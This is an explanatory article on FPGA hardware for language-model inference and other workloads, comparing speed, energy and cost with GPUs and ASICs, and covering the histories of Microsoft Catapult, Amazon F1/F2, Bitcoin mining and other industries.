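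The DSP blocks on the U55C multiply a 27-bit number by an 18-bit number, which is far wider than MXFP4 needs. Yang and colleagues therefore placed two weights side by side in one input, so that one multiplication handles both. In decimal, for example, multiplying 30,002 by 7 gives 210,014, which contains both 3 × 7 = 21 and 2 × 7 = 14. For BF16 weights, their circuit splits each number into two short pieces and sends them through the same multipliers. Separate units for MXFP4 and BF16 weights would have needed 29% more DSP blocks and 55% more lookup tables.

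With MXFP4 weights, the board decoded 1.15 to 1.87 times as fast as it did with BF16 weights. It could also run models with 8 billion weights at contexts of about 16,000 tokens, which had exceeded its memory in BF16. The simplified arithmetic made the models' predictions at most 0.7% worse on a standard measure.

The new circuits left less room for the rest of the design. Compared with a build for BF16 alone, the MXFP4 build used 64% more DSP blocks and 12% more lookup tables. Yang and colleagues had to halve the unit that handles most other calculations because they could not route the full-size version beside the new multipliers. As a result, one small model with a long context ran 9% slower in MXFP4 than in BF16 on the older build.

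A fixed chip can emulate the format in software. The GPU in this test was Nvidia's A40, which dates from 2020 and has no MXFP4 circuits either. Its software, Marlin, keeps the weights in MXFP4 in memory and converts them to BF16 just before each multiplication, so the A40 reads as few bytes per token as the FPGA. Reading the weights takes most of the time in decode, so this approach keeps most of the format's benefit.

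The A40 decoded 2.7 times as fast as the FPGA on average with a context of 512 tokens and 4.2 times as fast with 16,000. But it used more energy per token, about 1.75 times as much with the short context and 1.18 times with the long one. Yang and colleagues attribute the FPGA's energy advantage to its lower power consumption, since both chips read the same weights in the same format.

The new bitstream gave the board a capability that the A40 lacks, but it helped little in this comparison. Native support should matter most when arithmetic is the bottleneck, because conversion then takes time away from useful work. Arithmetic is the bottleneck in prefill and in large batches, where FPGAs are furthest behind.

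Reconfigurable hardware also doesn't guarantee quick adoption. Yang and colleagues published their FPGA system for combining MXFP4 weights with BF16 values three years after the MX standard, and they knew of no earlier one in use. By then, customers could already buy GPUs with built-in support for MX formats from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Those GPUs still convert MXFP4 weights before combining them with BF16 values, so the FPGA's circuit is more direct.

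### Small models, single users and older GPUs

All results in this table are for a single user, and speeds are for decode. In the last two columns, a number above 1 means the FPGA did better.

| Test | FPGA and model | Weights on FPGA / GPU | GPU and year | FPGA speed ÷ GPU speed | GPU energy ÷ FPGA energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | VHK158 (simulated), Llama 2 7B | about 3.5-bit / 4-bit | A100, 2020 | 0.47 | 2.9 |
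| He and colleagues | V80, Qwen3 1.7B | lookup tables / 4-bit | A100, 2020 | 1.10 | about 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | U280, Llama-3.2 1B | 4-bit / 16-bit | A100, 2020 | 1.64 | 3.1 |
| Liu | U50C, 194 million weights | 8-bit / 32-bit | RTX 5090, 2025 | 1.58 | 9.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | U55C, average of six models | MXFP4 and BF16 / the same | A40, 2020 | 0.37 | 1.75 |

The restriction to single users favours the FPGA most. Zeng and colleagues found that their FPGA's advantage shrank as they added users, and Yang and colleagues sized their circuit for one user, so a larger batch would soon exceed its arithmetic capacity. Single-user operation is realistic for a robot or a home assistant with its own chip, but a data centre serving thousands of people has good reason to batch their requests.

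The effect of model size is less consistent. The FPGA was faster only with models of under 2 billion weights, which are too small to use a large GPU fully. But in two of those three tests the GPU also used more bits per number, so size alone can't explain the results. In the *Cruella* tests, the FPGA fell further behind the A40 with smaller models, because the work that reads no weights took up a larger share of the time. The A40 was 2.1 times as fast as the FPGA with Llama-3.1-8B but 2.7 times as fast on average.

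Four of the five GPUs in the table date from 2020. The B200 has about four times the A100's memory bandwidth and seven times its 8-bit arithmetic, so the V80, which leads the A100 by 10%, would probably not lead the B200, even for one user. Some of the FPGAs are old too. The U280 and U55C use 16-nanometre technology, while the A100 uses 7 and the A40 uses 8. Researchers comparing the two technologies should correct for this difference, although buyers can choose only from the cards on sale.

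Energy is the FPGA's more dependable advantage, and it holds for every row of the table. However, these figures generally cover only the card, not the host computer. Suppose the FPGA card in the *Cruella* tests draws 60 watts and the A40 draws 4.7 times as much, the average ratio that Yang and colleagues report for short contexts. If the host adds 100 watts to each, the totals are 160 and 382 watts. The A40 is 2.7 times as fast, so it would use about 12% less energy per token than the FPGA. A low-power host would preserve more of the FPGA's advantage, which is another reason FPGAs suit small devices better than servers.

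Huang and colleagues avoid the FPGA's main weakness by having GPUs do all the prefill while an FPGA at another site helps with decode. The GPUs have to send the KV cache over a network, so the system compresses it and sends it layer by layer while prefill continues. With two V100 GPUs, one U280 and a 500 Mbit/s link, the system completed up to 4.1 times as many requests within its time limits as the GPUs did alone.

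In this comparison, the combined system has an extra chip. In the test with the largest gain, even a basic combination of the same GPUs and FPGA completed about 2.8 times as many requests as the GPUs alone, so much of the improvement came from having another device to decode on. The V100 also dates from 2017. A better test of the FPGA's value would compare adding it with adding a third GPU.

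## Price, access and the pull towards fixed chips

Programmers may want to try an FPGA after hearing that one can run a small language model on a third of a GPU's energy, but getting started was expensive in 2022. *What Happened with FPGA Acceleration?* put an Alveo card at over $3,000 and the software to program it at another $3,000. Its author had first learned CUDA on a $200 GPU at home. The cost of getting started has since changed for both FPGAs and GPUs.

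### What a first experiment costs in 2026

AMD's *Data Center Accelerator Cards* lists the Alveo U50 at $2,965, the U55C at $4,747 and the V80 at $9,495. According to AMD's *Designed Around Your Needs*, buyers of Alveo cards now get a year of the Vivado software free. After that, the cheapest standard subscription that covers these cards costs $2,400 a year, so a programmer who keeps a U50 for two years pays $5,365 in total.

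The buyer may also have to wait. AMD quotes a lead time of 10 weeks for the V80 and 24 weeks for a single U55C. The cards have no fans because AMD designed them for servers that blow air through the case. AMD's figures for Vivado's peak memory use range from 22 to 37 GB across the chip family that includes the U50 and U55C, which is more than many home PCs have. A second-hand card costs less, but old cards lose support. For example, AMD recommends the V80 instead of the older U250 for all new designs.

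GPUs have become more expensive too, partly because AI data centres have caused a memory shortage. In *Are Any Nvidia GPUs Really Affordable In 2026?*, Mears (2026) found no RTX 5060 below $449.99, although its list price is $299. An FPGA card with a year of tools therefore costs about 6.6 times as much as an entry-level Nvidia card, compared with 30 times in 2022. But many beginners don't buy a card at all, because a student with a suitable gaming PC already has the GPU, and CUDA is free.

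Small FPGA boards are also cheap, at roughly $20 to $200. AMD's free version of Vivado supports many of their chips, with limits on simulation and debugging. These boards are good for learning a hardware description language or building a gadget, but they rarely speed anything up. The Artix-7 35T, a common teaching chip, has 90 DSP blocks, which perform 18 billion multiplications a second at 200 MHz. The RTX 5050, which launched at $249 according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5050 Desktop & Laptops GPUs Bring Blackwell RTX To Gamers*, can do more than 300 times as many. *What Happened with FPGA Acceleration?* argues that cheap boards suit hardware engineers "who want to build a thing", not programmers who want to try acceleration.

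One exception is FeSens's *openTPU*, an accelerator developed by AI that runs small language models on a card with a Kintex-7 chip, which the free version of Vivado supports. But free access depends on AMD's decisions. In 2026 AMD planned to restrict the free version to Windows, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD leaves Linux FPGA users in the lurch* reported anger among researchers, students and hobbyists, many of whom use Linux. An AMD engineer quoted on Slashdot explained that close to 70% of customers used Windows. AMD now lists Linux as supported again.

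| Way to start | Initial cost | Later cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU already in the PC | $0 | $0 | Not every PC has one |
| New RTX 5060 | $450 | $0 | Price well above list |
| Small FPGA board | about $20–200 | $0 | Too slow for most acceleration |
| Rented FPGA | $1.98 an hour | $1.98 an hour | Access ends when payment does |
| Alveo U50 | $2,965 | $2,400 a year for tools | Needs a server or added cooling |

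FPGAs compare better on price with data-centre GPUs. *SpeedLLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives approximate prices of $8,000 for an Alveo U280, $12,000 for a V100S and $17,000 for an A100, and concludes that its FPGA design produces more tokens per dollar. However, the paper reports no GPU speeds, and its speed tests compare the design only with less optimised versions of itself, on a model with 15 million weights. Even if the conclusion is right, it is relevant to companies rather than to people learning to program, who rarely buy an A100.

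### Whether cloud rental solves access

Renting avoids most of these costs, so one could argue that price stopped being a barrier once Amazon began offering FPGAs by the hour. The smallest of Amazon's current F2 machines, introduced in AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025), has a single FPGA. Holori's *f2.6xlarge* lists it at $1.98 an hour, including 24 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory.

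At that rate, a short experiment is affordable. Building all four versions of the dot product, at six hours each, would take 24 hours and cost about $48. Building them on a machine without an FPGA would be cheaper. Amazon supplies Vivado on its own machines. People who build on their own computers need an Enterprise licence, according to AWS's *Enabling on-premises development with Xilinx tools*, and AMD charges at least $4,395 for one.

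Rented GPUs are cheaper still. Holori's *AWS g6f.large Price* lists a machine with a slice of a GPU at $0.202 an hour, about a tenth of the FPGA price. The FPGA machine is far larger, so the comparison is a poor measure of value for money, but a beginner has no smaller FPGA machine to choose. Google's Colab also offers some free GPU time. CloudPrice's *f2.6xlarge* lists the FPGA machine in only four of Amazon's regions.

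Unlike people who own FPGAs, users of a rental service all get the same model of chip. A developer can build one bitstream and share it with all of them, which avoids much of the portability problem. But each user also has to rent an FPGA for as long as they run the program, whereas a CUDA developer can give a program to people who already own the hardware. Cloud rental therefore solves most of the access problem for developers, but it does not create an installed base for their programs or shorten the six-hour builds.

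### When a custom chip becomes cheaper

Lower prices would help, but FPGA makers have trouble cutting them. *The History, Status, and Future of FPGAs* attributes this to the chips' "enormous surface area" and layers of intellectual property. It adds that cost hardly matters to companies testing a chip design but matters a great deal to telecom firms, which put FPGAs in products. Customers who ship many units have a strong reason to switch to an ASIC.

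The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a company can either put a $2,000 FPGA in each unit of its product or spend $20 million designing an ASIC that then costs $200 a unit. The ASIC saves $1,800 a unit, so it repays its design cost after

$20,000,000 ÷ ($2,000 − $200) = about 11,100 units

| Units sold | Total cost with FPGAs | Total cost with ASICs | ASIC cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
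| 1,000 | $2 million | $20.2 million | $20,200 |
| 11,111 | $22.2 million | $22.2 million | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | $200 million | $40 million | $400 |

Halving the FPGA's price to $1,000 raises the crossover to 25,000 units, so the FPGA maker keeps its customer for longer but still loses the best-selling products. Cheaper chip design lowers the crossover. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI used AI to help design its Jalapeño chip and halved the usual development time. If the design cost also halved, the crossover would fall to about 5,600 units. In practice it would fall by less, because a shorter design period doesn't reduce the cost of preparing a factory to make the chip.

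FPGAs do better when the circuit keeps changing. Suppose the same company needs five different circuits over the life of its product. It can load all five into the same FPGAs, but it has to design and buy five ASICs. The crossover then rises to 100,000 units, ignoring the engineers' time for each new FPGA circuit. With ten circuits, the ASICs never become cheaper, because the ten chips needed for each unit cost $2,000 before any design work.

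A calculation that stays the same, in a product that sells well, tends to move to an ASIC, while one that changes every week is often easier to run on a GPU, because a programmer can change its software in seconds. The best remaining uses for FPGAs have moderate volumes, occasional changes and some requirement that a GPU meets poorly, such as a very fast response.

Success had the opposite effect for GPUs, because growing sales paid for better software and chips. Some large GPU customers, such as OpenAI, have designed their own chips, but they gain less by switching than FPGA users do, because a GPU's circuits are already fixed. They also have to replace or adapt software written for CUDA. The most successful FPGA users are well prepared to switch, because their Verilog can serve as the starting point for an ASIC, as it did in Kuon and Rose's experiment.

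### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners went from CPUs to ASICs in about four years. Mining repeats one fixed calculation, the SHA-256 hash function applied twice, on slightly different inputs until a result falls below a target. The calculation needs very little memory and each attempt is independent, so it suits any parallel chip. Miners began with CPUs in 2009, moved to gaming GPUs in 2010 and started using FPGAs in 2011. The first ASIC machines reached customers in early 2013.

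| Hardware | Chip process | Million hashes per joule, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Radeon HD 5870 (GPU) | 40 nm | 2 |
| Spartan-6 LX150 (FPGA) | 45 nm | 20 |
| First Avalon machine (ASIC) | 110 nm | 100 |

FPGAs used about a tenth of the energy that GPUs used for the same amount of Bitcoin mining. But a Spartan-6 chip calculated only about half as many hashes per second as the Radeon GPU, so FPGA mining made the most sense for people with high electricity bills. Then Avalon released an ASIC that was five times as efficient as the FPGA, even though its manufacturing process was more than two generations older. Old processes are relatively cheap to design for, so Avalon had to sell fewer machines to recover its design costs.

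Bitcoin mining automatically became harder as ASICs joined the network, and older hardware soon earned less than its electricity cost. GPU owners could play games, sell their cards to gamers or mine other currencies, including Ethereum until 2022. Many FPGA mining boards had little memory and a slow connection to the computer, which made them hard to use for anything else, so the large number of FPGAs that miners had bought did not become a useful installed base.

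Bitcoin mining is an extreme case of the pull towards fixed chips. Its hash function never changes, so an ASIC's inflexibility hardly matters to a miner. AI models change all the time, which should keep FPGAs useful for longer.

### AI start-ups that move to their own chips

Several AI hardware companies treat FPGAs as a temporary stage before a fixed chip. HyperAccel, a South Korean start-up, ran its language-model processor on Alveo cards in a server called Orion, then designed a chip called Bertha for Samsung's 4-nanometre process.

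The American company Positron already has customers for its FPGA system, Atlas, which runs at Oracle's cloud service, according to Peddie (2026), in *Positron’s Asimov puts memory first*. Its next product, due in 2027, is an ASIC called Asimov. In September 2026 Positron announced financing of up to $875 million at a stated valuation of $5 billion, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Positron wins new backing for an AI chip built around cheaper memory*. That title and the headline of Deutscher (2026), *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*, suggest that the coming chip and its memory attracted investors.

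Positron claims that Asimov will produce five times as many tokens per dollar and per watt as Nvidia's Rubin, but customers can't test this until the chip ships. The 8-billion-weight model in MXFP4 reads 4.25 GB per token, so at its published bandwidth of 2.76 TB per second, Asimov could generate at most about 650 tokens per second for one user. That is more than three times the V80's maximum but about a third of the B200's. Any advantage over Nvidia would have to come from price, power and memory capacity, which can be up to 2.3 TB per chip.

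Apex Compute, which is at an earlier stage, says it measured its FPGA design running Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, 2.06 times as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a compact computer for robots and similar devices. It projects that its own 12-nanometre chip will be 20 times as fast as the Jetson, cost a fifth as much and use less than 10 watts. The company had scheduled the chip's design to go to the factory in the third quarter of 2026 and still lists it as in progress.

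The projected tenfold gain over the FPGA comes from roughly ten times the memory bandwidth, a clock nearly five times as fast and a second processing engine. Only part of that gain requires an ASIC. The ASIC would have about 104 GB per second of bandwidth, and the Alveo U55C, an FPGA card, already has more than four times as much. But a U55C costs $4,747, which is too expensive for most robots. Apex needs an ASIC mainly to get a low price and low power at high volume.

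These companies may still help other FPGA users. Apex sells an FPGA board with a working example and publishes releases that others can use to reproduce its benchmarks. But if the fixed chips succeed, Apex and its competitors will have less reason to keep improving their FPGA versions.

### A similar crossover in carbon emissions

In *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability*, Choppali Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria (April 2026) published a calculation with the same structure, using carbon emissions instead of money. Their model adds up the emissions from designing, making, running, replacing and disposing of chips. It assumes that each new application needs a new ASIC, while an FPGA only needs a new bitstream.

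In the neural-network case, the FPGA has four times the ASIC's area and uses three times its power for the same performance. Its total emissions are 164% higher than the ASIC's for one application but 46% lower for five, because each application needs its own ASIC, while nearly all the FPGA's emissions come at the start and reusing it adds little. The FPGA's emissions fall below the ASICs' at three applications for neural networks and six for image processing, though the image-processing FPGA loses this advantage above about 900,000 units.

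These results depend heavily on the area ratio. Kuon and Rose's average ratios were 18 to 35, and a ratio of four is close to their best case. An FPGA 18 times as large as the ASIC would have to be used for many more applications to make up for its manufacture.

The comparison with GPUs is less convincing. Choppali Sudarshan and colleagues assume that one GPU design can support between two and five applications. In their high-performance case, the FPGA produces less carbon from the fifth application if each GPU design supports two, but only from the eleventh if each supports five. In a case where the GPU is more energy-efficient, the FPGA does not catch up within 32 applications if each GPU design supports five. Real GPUs run thousands of different programs, so the FPGA would need even more applications to produce less carbon. The model also assumes that GPUs need replacing about every three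 years and FPGAs every seven and a half.

In one case, processing data from a particle detector at CERN, the FPGA produces less carbon than the GPU at every volume and lifetime tested because it needs less than half the area and power. FPGAs are already popular for this kind of specialised work.

### An FPGA in every PC

If price and volume are the main obstacles, a computer maker could try to remove both by putting an FPGA in every PC. Programmers would have one to experiment with, and their users would have one too. Mass production would also bring the price down.

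Someone would have to pay for FPGAs in PCs before they had many uses. If a small FPGA added $20 to the cost of a PC, putting one in each of the roughly 250 million PCs sold worldwide in a year would cost $5 billion. Gamers paid for the first GPUs because games used them from the start. But ordinary processors already contain fixed circuits for the obvious household uses of an FPGA, such as playing video and encrypting files.

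Apple came closest to trying this, though on a small scale. In 2019 it sold Afterburner, a $2,000 FPGA card for the Mac Pro that sped up professional video editing. Customers could not load their own circuits into it. Two years later, Apple built fixed circuits for the video formats Afterburner handled into its laptop processors, which brought the function to many more people without an FPGA.

A PC with an open FPGA would attract some experiments that Apple's card ruled out. But its programmers would still face builds that take hours and need a new bitstream for each year's chip. The operating system would also have to let several programs share the FPGA and stop harmful circuits from damaging it or spying on other programs.

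### AMD's laptop neural processors

The AI Engine, developed by the FPGA company Xilinx, did reach ordinary PCs. It is a grid of small processors, each with its own memory, joined by configurable connections. Xilinx built it into some of its Versal chips beside the usual lookup tables. AMD bought Xilinx in 2022 and, starting in 2023, put a version in its Ryzen laptop processors, which it sold as a neural processing unit (NPU). AMD lists the VCK5000, a development card that combines AI Engines with FPGA logic, at $13,195, while laptop buyers get the smaller version as part of the main processor.

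In 2024, Microsoft gave PC makers a reason to include NPUs by requiring a fast one in any machine sold as a "Copilot+ PC". Millions of people now own an AMD NPU. These NPUs run instructions, so developers can compile programs for them without hours of placement and routing. Wide ownership and quick compilation gave AMD's NPU a much better start than any FPGA had.

A small independent team wrote FastFlowLM, which runs language models on AMD's NPUs, and researchers use AMD's open-source tools to program the grid directly. But most owners use their NPU only through features from Microsoft, AMD or a few large software companies. The standard Linux kernel did not include a driver for the NPU until 2025, which delayed many of the people most likely to experiment with it. CUDA had about 25,000 active developers by around 2009, two years after its release. After three years, there is little sign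 of a comparable developer community around AMD's NPU.

Laptops with an AMD NPU also contain a GPU, which already has more software. The NPU and GPU share the laptop's memory, so the same bandwidth limits both when a language model generates text for one user. The NPU can save battery power, but it may not give developers more speed. Intel and Qualcomm design their NPUs differently, so low-level code for AMD's NPU won't run on theirs.

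The NPU is an imperfect guide to how an FPGA would fare, because it is built for neural networks and can't become an arbitrary circuit. An FPGA in the same laptops might interest people with other uses in mind, such as designing processors or handling radio signals. But there would probably be fewer of them than people who want to run AI models, and their tools would be harder to learn.

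## What happened when data centres and other industries adopted FPGAs

Price and difficulty matter less to a large company, which can buy thousands of FPGAs and hire hardware engineers to program them. Several companies have done this, but it doesn't necessarily lead to organic growth, because one expert team can write a circuit for one job and install it in every server the company owns. That creates a large market for FPGAs but hardly any new FPGA programmers. Microsoft kept most of its FPGAs for its own engineers, while Amazon rented them to anyone.

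### Microsoft's Catapult

In Project Catapult, Microsoft used FPGAs to speed up its search engine, Bing, and published the results in 2014. When someone searches, Bing selects candidate pages and then ranks them. To rank a page, it calculates thousands of features, such as how often the search terms appear, and combines them into a score.

GPUs were poorly suited to Bing's ranking because it applied thousands of different operations to one page. Microsoft could have collected pages into batches for a GPU, but users would have waited longer. Its servers also had power and cooling for only a 25-watt card, far less than a powerful GPU needs.

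On the FPGA, Microsoft's engineers built 43 small circuits that read the same page simultaneously and calculated nearly 4,500 features. The formulas that combined these features varied too much between versions of the ranking model to be worth building into circuits, so the engineers designed a small processor to run them and fitted 60 copies on one chip. A final stage produced the score. The whole process took seven FPGAs, plus a spare, so Microsoft gave each server one FPGA and linked the FPGAs of 48 servers through a separate network.

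Microsoft tested the system on 1,632 servers, 672 of which did the ranking. With FPGAs, each ranking server handled 95% more work within the same time limit. At an average load, the 95th-percentile response time fell by 29%. Microsoft said the FPGAs added less than 30% to the total cost of a server. Work that once needed 100 servers would therefore need about 51, which would cost at most as much as 66 ordinary servers (51 × 1.3), a saving of about a third.

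Microsoft's engineers translated more than 30,000 lines of Bing's C++ into Verilog by hand, reproducing known bugs so that the results would match. Bing was large enough to justify the effort, but few other programs are. Microsoft's team expected programming difficulty to be the biggest obstacle to wider use of FPGAs in data centres.

### From search to networking and AI

Microsoft later placed the FPGA between each server's ordinary network card and the network cable. It has used FPGA cards in this position in all the servers of its Azure cloud service since 2015, according to notes by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist.

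An Azure server can host virtual machines for several customers, and Microsoft has to check each packet of data against rules about which machines may communicate. Microsoft can't rent out any part of the CPU that does this checking. Microsoft's *Azure SmartNIC* describes AccelNet, which has checked packets on FPGAs since 2016. Data travels between two virtual machines in under 15 microseconds, at 32 gigabits per second.

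By 2018, Microsoft was putting these cards in every new server in its fleet of more than a million, but Azure's customers couldn't load circuits into them. Old cards now appear on eBay, but Lockwood notes that they don't work straight away in a standard server, and hobbyists have been trying to work out how to use them. A second-hand gaming GPU of the same age can run CUDA programs as soon as its owner installs the driver.

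Microsoft also ran neural networks on FPGAs in Project Brainwave, which kept a network's weights in on-chip memory and processed each request as it arrived instead of waiting to fill a batch. In 2017 Microsoft reported running a large network in under a millisecond per request. Engineers could load improved designs onto the same chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Accelerates its Brainwave AI with Intel FPGAs*. Customers could try Brainwave in Microsoft's cloud and, according to Microsoft's *Accelerated AI with Azure Machine Learning service on Azure Data Box Edge*, on a device for their own premises. They chose from a short list of image-recognition networks and did not design any circuits themselves. Microsoft has since retired the device.

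Large language models probably removed much of Brainwave's advantage, because their weights don't fit in on-chip memory. Storing the 4.25 GB of weights from the earlier 8-billion-weight example would take about 150 of the Stratix 10 chips that Brainwave used. Microsoft now has its own ASIC for AI. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 7 TB per second, more than eight times that of the V80, AMD's FPGA card.

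Azure still uses FPGAs for storage and networking. Microsoft handles storage on an FPGA that it can update across its fleet. Its MANA network card contains an Altera Agilex 7 FPGA, according to Lockwood. Microsoft planned to start using the card for older types of virtual machine in April 2026.

Later cards may not use FPGAs. *Powering Modern Cloud Workloads with Azure Boost* (Uritsky, 2025) announced a system with twice the network speed but didn't specify its chips. *Microsoft bolsters Azure infra with Fungible-derived DPU* (Blocks and Files) reports that Microsoft has also developed its own data processing unit, a chip for storage and networking. AMD (2026) says that Azure uses AMD's Pensando processors, which aren't FPGAs, in parts of its network.

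Microsoft also rents FPGAs to outside programmers, on machines with one to four Alveo U250 cards, but it will shut these machines down on 31 May 2027. All three replacements it recommends use Nvidia GPUs.

### Amazon's F1 and F2

Amazon made a more serious attempt to attract independent programmers when it introduced the F1 machines in 2016. Its announcement, *AWS Announces Seven New Compute Services and Capabilities*, promised "custom FPGA hardware acceleration for all". Customers could rent up to eight Xilinx FPGAs, write circuits in an HDL or OpenCL, and sell finished accelerators through Amazon's online marketplace.

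More than 2,000 people or organisations asked to join the preview, and Amazon gave over 200 developers access, according to AWS's *EC2 F1 Instances with FPGAs*, its announcement of the full launch in April 2017. The University of California, Los Angeles, planned an F1 lab for a parallel computing class. The start-up Reconfigure.io let people program the FPGAs in Go, an ordinary programming language. Other early partners sold finished products for analysing DNA (Edico Genome), searching large data sets (Ryft) and compressing video at 80 frames per second (NGCodec). AWS's *Amazon EC2 F1 Instances Adds New Features and Performance Improvements* (2018) listed much the same uses, along with security and machine learning.

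There is no public count of F1's users, but Amazon's investment gives some idea of demand. The second generation, F2, arrived in December 2024 (AWS News Feed, *Now Available*, 2024), more than seven years after F1's full launch. In the meantime, Amazon introduced three generations of its most powerful Nvidia GPU machines. It would probably have replaced F1 sooner if demand had been growing quickly. Still, Amazon bought new FPGAs, so enough customers must have wanted them.

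AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* features two customers, both of which sell products that hide the FPGA from users. NeuroBlade's product speeds up database queries. Illumina, which bought Edico Genome in 2018, sells DRAGEN, software that turns a DNA sequencer's output into a list of a person's genetic variants.

The drug company AstraZeneca, which uses DRAGEN, worked with Amazon and Illumina to test the move from F1 to F2. Pillai, Powers and colleagues report in *Evaluating next‑generation cloud compute for large‑scale genomic processing* that F2 cut processing time by about 60% and cost by about 70% on 11 samples. The lists of variants matched exactly for the five samples whose output the team compared. AstraZeneca's researchers didn't have to rebuild any circuits, because Illumina supplies the software. But the test compared two generations of FPGA machine, so it can't show whether a GPU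 would have been faster or cheaper.

The change was harder for users of FireSim, an open-source system from the University of California, Berkeley, that simulates new chip designs on FPGAs. FireSim is one of the few FPGA projects that came close to growing organically. Anyone with an Amazon account could rent the hardware, run the software and build on it.

AWS set 20 December 2025 as F1's last day. Six months before the shutdown, a user asked on FireSim's forum whether the software would still run on Amazon's cloud. Abraham Gonzalez replied in that thread, *AWS EC2 F1 instance is no longer supporrted for new users* (2025), that the team planned to move to F2 but was "stalled" until Amazon supplied a ready-made circuit for moving data between the FPGA and the host computer. According to AWS, the shell it provided for F2 left 88% of the chip free for the user but did not include this circuit.

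### Forecasts and outcomes

FPGA makers and some researchers had expected much wider use. In The Next Platform's *FPGAs Edging Closer to the Enterprise Starting Line*, Russell Tessier of the University of Massachusetts said that easier tools and closer links with processors would open new markets. In The Next Platform's *FPGAs Held Back in HPC, But Hope on the Horizon*, Wim Vanderbauwhede of the University of Glasgow thought FPGAs might follow GPUs, which had gone from experimental clusters to leading supercomputers in five years. He also reported that preparing a scientific program for an FPGA took one person about a month.

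Both articles appeared around the time Intel bought Altera for $16.7 billion in 2015. Intel told investors that up to a third of cloud servers could use FPGAs by 2020. It also planned server processors with an FPGA in the same package, which hpc.social expected in the second half of 2018. Intel sold one such processor in limited numbers and never released a successor.

Xilinx made a similar bet. In 2018 it announced a "Datacenter First" strategy, and its chief executive told analysts that Xilinx was no longer an FPGA company, according to *The History, Status, and Future of FPGAs*. In early 2020 its technology chief, Ivo Bolsens, told The Next Platform that data centres might eventually have 16 FPGAs for every CPU.

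Some of the site's readers had heard similar predictions before. One remembered a researcher saying in 2013 that a new OpenCL driver would be the FPGA's breakthrough, and said that every trade show of the past decade had announced "The Year Of The FPGA".

Bolsens was right that accelerators would do more of the computing than CPUs, at least in AI data centres, but most of those accelerators are GPUs. Intel's forecast came partly true through Microsoft's network cards, which help run the cloud, but customers can't use them for their own calculations.

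AMD bought Xilinx in 2022, in a share deal worth about $49 billion when it closed. Intel sold 51% of Altera to the investment firm Silver Lake in April 2025, valuing the whole company at $8.75 billion, about half what Intel had paid for it. *Altera unveils Agilex 2X, betting on AI developers to expand programmable computing* (Furrier, 2026) reports that Altera announced in September 2026 that its parent company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. As the title suggests, Altera now hopes that AI tools will bring it more developers.

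Altera's lower value partly reflects Intel's own problems. Intel was losing money and needed cash when it sold, and it had repeatedly replaced Altera's programming tools. The companies' published revenues show more directly how differently the FPGA and GPU businesses have grown:

| Business | Around 2015 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Altera | $1.9 billion (2014) | $1.5 billion (2024) |
| Xilinx, now most of AMD's embedded division | $2.4 billion (year to March 2015) | $3.5 billion (2025) |
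| Nvidia's data-centre division | $0.34 billion (year to January 2016) | $107.6 billion (latest quarter alone) |

Around 2015, the two FPGA companies together had almost 13 times the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division. At its latest rate, that division takes in $5 billion, the FPGA companies' combined annual revenue, in just over four days. The AMD figure includes some ordinary processors and excludes cards that AMD sells to data centres, and the Nvidia figure includes networking equipment. Correcting for these would not change the comparison much.

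FPGA revenue has grown modestly overall, so Intel and Xilinx were wrong about how much FPGAs would grow in computing. The chips have still kept their market and remained useful in other work.

### Where FPGAs lasted

High-frequency trading firms compete to respond first when a price changes. *What Happened with FPGA Acceleration?* puts their FPGAs' response time at tens of nanoseconds, about 100 times faster than the best software. The firms publish little about their systems, but in a 2024 industry benchmark an AMD card made for traders responded in 13.9 nanoseconds. A GPU can't match this speed because just sending it the data takes longer.

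In electronic trading, an FPGA can read the price in a message before the rest of the message has arrived. Ordinary software waits for the whole message, which takes 80 nanoseconds to arrive if it is 100 bytes long and sent over a 10-gigabit link, and then processes it step by step. Designing an ASIC for this work rarely makes sense because trading rules change often and each firm needs few chips.

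At 32 gigabits per second, the speed of Microsoft's AccelNet network cards, a full-size packet of 1,500 bytes arrives every 375 nanoseconds. At 200 gigabits per second, one arrives every 60 nanoseconds, or 180 clock cycles on a 3 GHz processor core. A CPU would need several cores to keep up, but an FPGA can process many packets at once in a pipeline. Microsoft can also change the rules for handling packets by loading a new circuit. However, Amazon does the equivalent work on its own fixed chips, called Nitro, so cloud networking doesn't require an FPGA.

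FPGAs suit genomics because DNA has only four letters, so each letter needs just two bits. CPUs and GPUs are designed for much wider numbers, while an FPGA designer can build thousands of small circuits that compare letters at once. Amazon claims that its FPGA-based F2 machines can process sequencing data up to 30 times as fast as its latest CPU machines. It gives no comparison with GPUs, and Nvidia now offers competing GPU software called Parabricks.

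**Chip emulation.** An FPGA gives engineers a working version of a new chip's circuit to test before the chip is manufactured. A prototype running at 50 MHz needs one minute to do what the finished 3 GHz chip will do in a second, while the software simulation described earlier needs more than eleven days. A mistake in a manufactured chip can cost millions of dollars, so customers will pay a high price for FPGAs. GPUs are less likely to replace FPGAs in this use than in any other.

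In CERN's Large Hadron Collider, beams of particles cross up to 40 million times a second. The experiments can store only a small fraction of the data, so a system called a trigger selects what to keep. At one experiment, CMS, the first stage of the trigger must make each selection within about 4 microseconds, during which another 160 crossings take place. An FPGA pipeline can accept new data continuously and deliver every result after the same number of clock ticks.

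GPUs can do this work when the deadline is looser. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (Giasemis, 2025) describes a neural network that reconstructs particle tracks and runs entirely on GPUs in the first-level trigger of LHCb, another CERN experiment. LHCb sends its data to servers with enough memory to hold it, so the trigger doesn't have to decide within a few microseconds. FPGA cards still collect the data from the detector.

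The oil industry's experience also suggests that FPGAs stay in use longest where timing is strict. Around 2007, Maxeler Technologies supplied Chevron with FPGAs to process seismic data, and other oil companies followed for a few years. Most of this work now runs on CPUs and GPUs, according to *The History, Status, and Future of FPGAs*. Oil companies want their results sooner, but a calculation that takes days doesn't fail if one step finishes a microsecond late.

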